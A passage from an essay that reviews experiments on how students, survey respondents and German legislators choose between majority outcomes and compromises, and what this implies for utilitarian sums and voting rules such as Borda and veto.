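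Students compromised somewhat less when the options were donations to Swiss political parties. The share who gave second place more than half a point fell by about 14 percentage points. Surveys of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who directed donations to charities, had results similar to each other and to those of the student experiment.

The surveys also included a question about an election between two candidates. The first would exhilarate some citizens and devastate many others, while the second was nobody's favourite but acceptable to most. About 80% of respondents said the second better represented the will of the citizens. This isn't evidence against judging candidates by the sum of utilities, because the first candidate would devastate more people than they would exhilarate, so the second could easily have the higher sum. Respondents' answers were also only weakly related to their choices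 for groups of five.

### What a third option reveals

One variation shows why so many people's choices resemble scoring rules. Three of five workers preferred B to A, but one of the other two ranked B last, below an unpopular option C. Nobody ranked A last, and 63% of students chose A. When C was unavailable but still shown in the workers' rankings, 57% chose A. When the researchers removed C from the rankings too, fewer than 1% did.

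The students seem to have used C as a clue to how strongly people felt. Someone who ranks B below C, which almost everyone dislikes, probably dislikes B a great deal. Arrow's independence condition forbids using C's position this way. Few of these students followed the condition once they had useful information about a third option, even though it sounds reasonable.

The clue can also mislead. Someone who saw only the rankings in the 100-voter election and reasoned like most of these students would choose B in both versions, even though A has the highest total utility in the second.

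### Does compromise conflict with the sum?

A utilitarian can favour compromise too, if people like their first two choices almost equally and loathe the third. To test this explanation, Ambuehl and Bernheim asked students to guess how much workers would need to be paid to do their first, second and third choices of task. They asked similar questions about the party donations. Students whose guesses placed a higher value on second choices tended to choose compromises more often.

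This explains only part of the pattern. A student's guesses about tasks were unrelated to the same student's guesses about donations, yet students who compromised more in one setting also did so in the other. They seem to have given the ranks some weight apart from what they thought the ranks implied about utility. In a revised version of the paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambühl and Bernheim (2024) also conclude that ranks matter both as evidence about utility and in their own right.

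The most direct comparison with a utilitarian sum comes from a study of German politicians. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, invited all 2,588 members of the federal and state parliaments to take part, and 423 did. In each of six cases, they chose which of three political foundations would receive €30, based on how five citizens ranked them. The foundations were anonymous, so legislators couldn't support their own side.

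The legislators also guessed how much a citizen would pay to bring about a donation to each foundation, or to prevent it. On average they guessed €17.85 for a citizen's first choice, €6.36 for the second and −€0.71 for the third. The gap between first and second is more than one and a half times the gap between second and third. A legislator who maximised the sum of these payments would therefore give less weight to compromise options than the Borda count does.

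For example, three citizens rank A first and two rank it last, while B is first for two and second for three. The average guesses give A €52 and B €55, and about three-quarters of legislators chose B. In another case, four citizens rank A first and one ranks it last, while all five rank B second. A's total is now €71 and B's is €32, but a quarter of legislators still chose B. Most of them agreed with the sum in both cases. Across all six cases, however, the 238 legislators who gave complete guesses departed from it often:

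| | If they maximised guessed payments | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's option | 64% | 41% |
| Compromise | 30% | 56% |
| Third option | 6% | 3% |

This is good evidence that many legislators give extra weight to whoever would get their last choice. It is weaker evidence that they reject a sum of utilities, because what someone would pay for a donation imperfectly measures how much it matters to them. Ambuehl and colleagues also fitted a formula that raises each guessed payment to a power before adding them. A power of 1 gives the ordinary sum, and a lower power gives more weight to people who get less. They estimated the power at 0.74 with a standard error of 0.34, which doesn't rule out 1.

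Most legislators did not follow a strict "maximin" principle, which makes the worst outcome for anyone as good as possible. In the case where four citizens rank A first and one ranks it last, maximin requires B, but only a quarter of legislators chose it. The University of Mannheim's summary of this research, *How Politicians Really Decide* (2026), describes members of centrist parties as following maximin. They did lean further towards compromise than members of the parties at either end, but on average no party's members gave significantly less weight to avoiding last choices than to granting first choices.

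The legislators' choices were also much like those of the German public. Ambuehl and colleagues compared them with the choices of more than a thousand members of the public and found no significant difference. The public didn't expect this much compromise from either group. So a voter who thinks other people want the majority to get its way may be wrong.

These findings support giving extra weight to the people who lose most, rather than using majority rule or the unadjusted sum. They are less informative about a sum with a floor. Most students accepted a last choice in the case where four other people gained, which they would not have done if they had treated every last choice as falling below the floor. But a floor might lie much lower than anything at stake in these experiments. A floor was more important to Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's groups, which isn't surprising because they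 were choosing principles for income, where falling below a minimum could mean poverty.

### Choosing a procedure

People can prefer a compromise outcome without wanting a procedure designed to produce one. DeScioli and Bokemper (2019), in *Intuitive Political Theory*, asked participants whether a group should decide by voting, consensus, leadership or chance. When members had conflicting interests or information, participants preferred majority voting to the other three. Their support for voting fell considerably when the group included a vulnerable minority.

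This preference for majority voting is compatible with the rarity of majoritarian choices in the experiments with groups of five, because the students and legislators in those experiments knew everyone's rankings and had nothing to gain from the result. A group choosing a procedure can't assume that its leader will be as well informed or impartial, and a consensus requirement lets one stubborn member block everything. Nettle and Saxe make a similar distinction in *'If men were angels, no government would be necessary'*, proposing that people use one mental system to judge which outcomes would be ideal and another to predict how other citizens will behave, and that the second affects how people think society should regulate behaviour.

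Experts also seem to judge procedures differently from results. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote among 22 voting theorists on 18 rules, in which approval voting came first and instant-runoff voting second. Among the students who chose results directly, only 5% to 7% behaved as if following any kind of runoff rule. Unlike the theorists, the students had no reason to consider strategy or practicality.

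In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues let participants set the majority threshold. For each of 21 sets of possible gains and losses from a proposed change, participants said how many votes the change should need to pass. They knew how likely each gain or loss was, but not what they personally would gain or lose. For three of the sets, they then learned their own gain or loss and voted under a threshold drawn at random from the group's suggestions.

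This setup is close to a laboratory version of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Everyone draws their gain or loss from the same distribution, so the threshold that maximises a person's own expected payoff also maximises the group's expected total. When opponents stood to lose more than supporters stood to gain, participants generally asked for a larger majority, in line with the earlier argument about unequal stakes. They showed no clear attachment to simple majority rule for its own sake.

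However, fewer than half of the thresholds participants suggested were the best available. On average, the suggestions would have achieved only 63% of the possible gain, though this was still better than using simple majority rule every time. Some participants protected minorities too little, others protected them too much, and a few consistently protected the side with less at stake. In a later version of the paper, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues report no significant bias towards too much or too little protection. People can roughly adjust a voting rule to the stakes, but we can learn little about morality from these results, because a purely selfish participant would have tried to choose the same thresholds.

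People choose more selfishly once they know their own position. Hoffmann and Renes found that people's preferences among rules depended on how much they expected to gain under each, even when a more efficient rule was available. Matthias Weber (not the Weber who devised the effectiveness measure) studied how many votes to give delegates who represent groups of different sizes, a question that arises in bodies such as the European Union. Everyone in his experiment had the same amount at stake. Grüner and colleagues report that in both studies, people's choices differed depending on whether they already knew their own position. Surveys of real voters' preferred electoral systems therefore partly reflect which system they expect to help their side.

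The rule can also change how people react to losing. In the laboratory games of *When do conflicting parties share political power*, a minority could punish the majority for how it had treated them. Minorities punished a bad result more severely when the rule gave each group power in proportion to its size than when it gave the majority all the power. The researchers suggest that people judge the result against what the rule led them to expect. A fairer procedure may make losing easier to accept when the results seem fair too, but a minority that has been promised a share of power may be angrier if it then gets nothing.

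### Is common opinion evidence?

Many philosophers test moral theories against the judgements people are most confident about, and revise whichever seems less secure. Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. On this approach, the repeated preference for compromise counts against the unadjusted sum of utilities. Students, legislators and survey respondents in several countries all tended to give extra weight to those who lose most, which is harder to dismiss than one philosopher's reaction to a thought experiment like the utility monster.

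There is also a democratic reason to take such opinions seriously. Ambuehl and Bernheim suggest that policy makers in a representative democracy arguably ought to defer to citizens' judgements about how to combine preferences. This would give public opinion authority even when it is mistaken. Ambuehl and colleagues add the practical reason that politicians are less likely to follow advice based on value judgements they reject. A reformer who says a rule "maximises utility" may therefore need to explain what happens to the people who lose out under it.

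The opposing view is that popularity doesn't make a moral principle true, and that these judgements are unreliable. Ambuehl and Bernheim displayed the same rankings in three kinds of table. The Borda count was more common than the near-veto rule with two of the layouts and less common with the third, but no moral theory makes the right choice depend on the layout of a table. The overall preference for compromise remained across the layouts, so this objection counts mainly against using the studies to set an exact value for second place.

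Utilitarians can also say that people confuse utility with the things that produce it. People are used to allowing for diminishing returns when they divide money. If they do the same when the numbers already represent utility, they allow for diminishing returns twice. The experiments with rankings avoid this problem because they don't state utilities, but then people who choose a compromise may be either guessing about utility or applying a principle of fairness. The legislators' guesses about payments help to separate these two explanations, but imperfectly.

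People's choices also depend on the perspective researchers ask them to take. Ambuehl and Bernheim note that people in experiments tend to make utilitarian decisions when they choose before knowing their own place in society. People who choose for strangers tend to compromise. The same person could thus support maximizing total utility as a future member of a group and reject it as an outside judge, and a survey can't show which perspective is morally better. Harsanyi would choose the future member's. But Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's groups also chose before they knew their own incomes, and they wanted a guaranteed minimum.

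The studies are some evidence against the truth version of the utilitarian claim, but only if common judgement counts as evidence. They fit the one-good version well, because most people were willing to let enough people's gains outweigh one person's loss. The proxy version depends less on whether popular opinion is correct. A theorist who doubts that it is can still use it to pick a rival measure, then check whether that measure ranks the voting rules differently.

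Suppose, as the typical student thinks, that a second place should count for 0.65 of a first place. With three candidates, random rankings and a large electorate, the Borda count then achieves about 99% of the possible gain, veto 94% and plurality 77%. If a second place should count for 0.9, as a near-veto student might think, veto achieves almost 100%, Borda 91% and plurality 58%. By the sum of uniform utilities, Borda scored 87% and the other two 75% each. Under both students' standards, Borda stays well ahead of plurality, but veto does much better than it did under the sum. Veto overtakes Borda if a second place is worth more than about 0.73 of a first place.

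The legislators' estimated formula makes less difference. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and we raise them to the power of 0.74 before adding, the best scoring rule gives second place 0.53 of a point, which is almost the Borda count. The standard error is large, so the best score for second place could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.65.

None of this tests whether people think a voting rule should count how strongly voters care, which is the feature that distinguishes score voting from ranked rules. The students and legislators saw rankings, so they never had to decide whether 40 people who care intensely should defeat 60 who care a little. DeScioli and Bokemper's participants became less willing to use majority voting when a minority was vulnerable, but vulnerable people are not always the ones with strong preferences. A wealthy minority, for example, may care intensely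 about keeping a tax exemption. To learn whether ordinary judgement supports score voting, researchers would have to vary how much the minority cares separately from how badly off it is.
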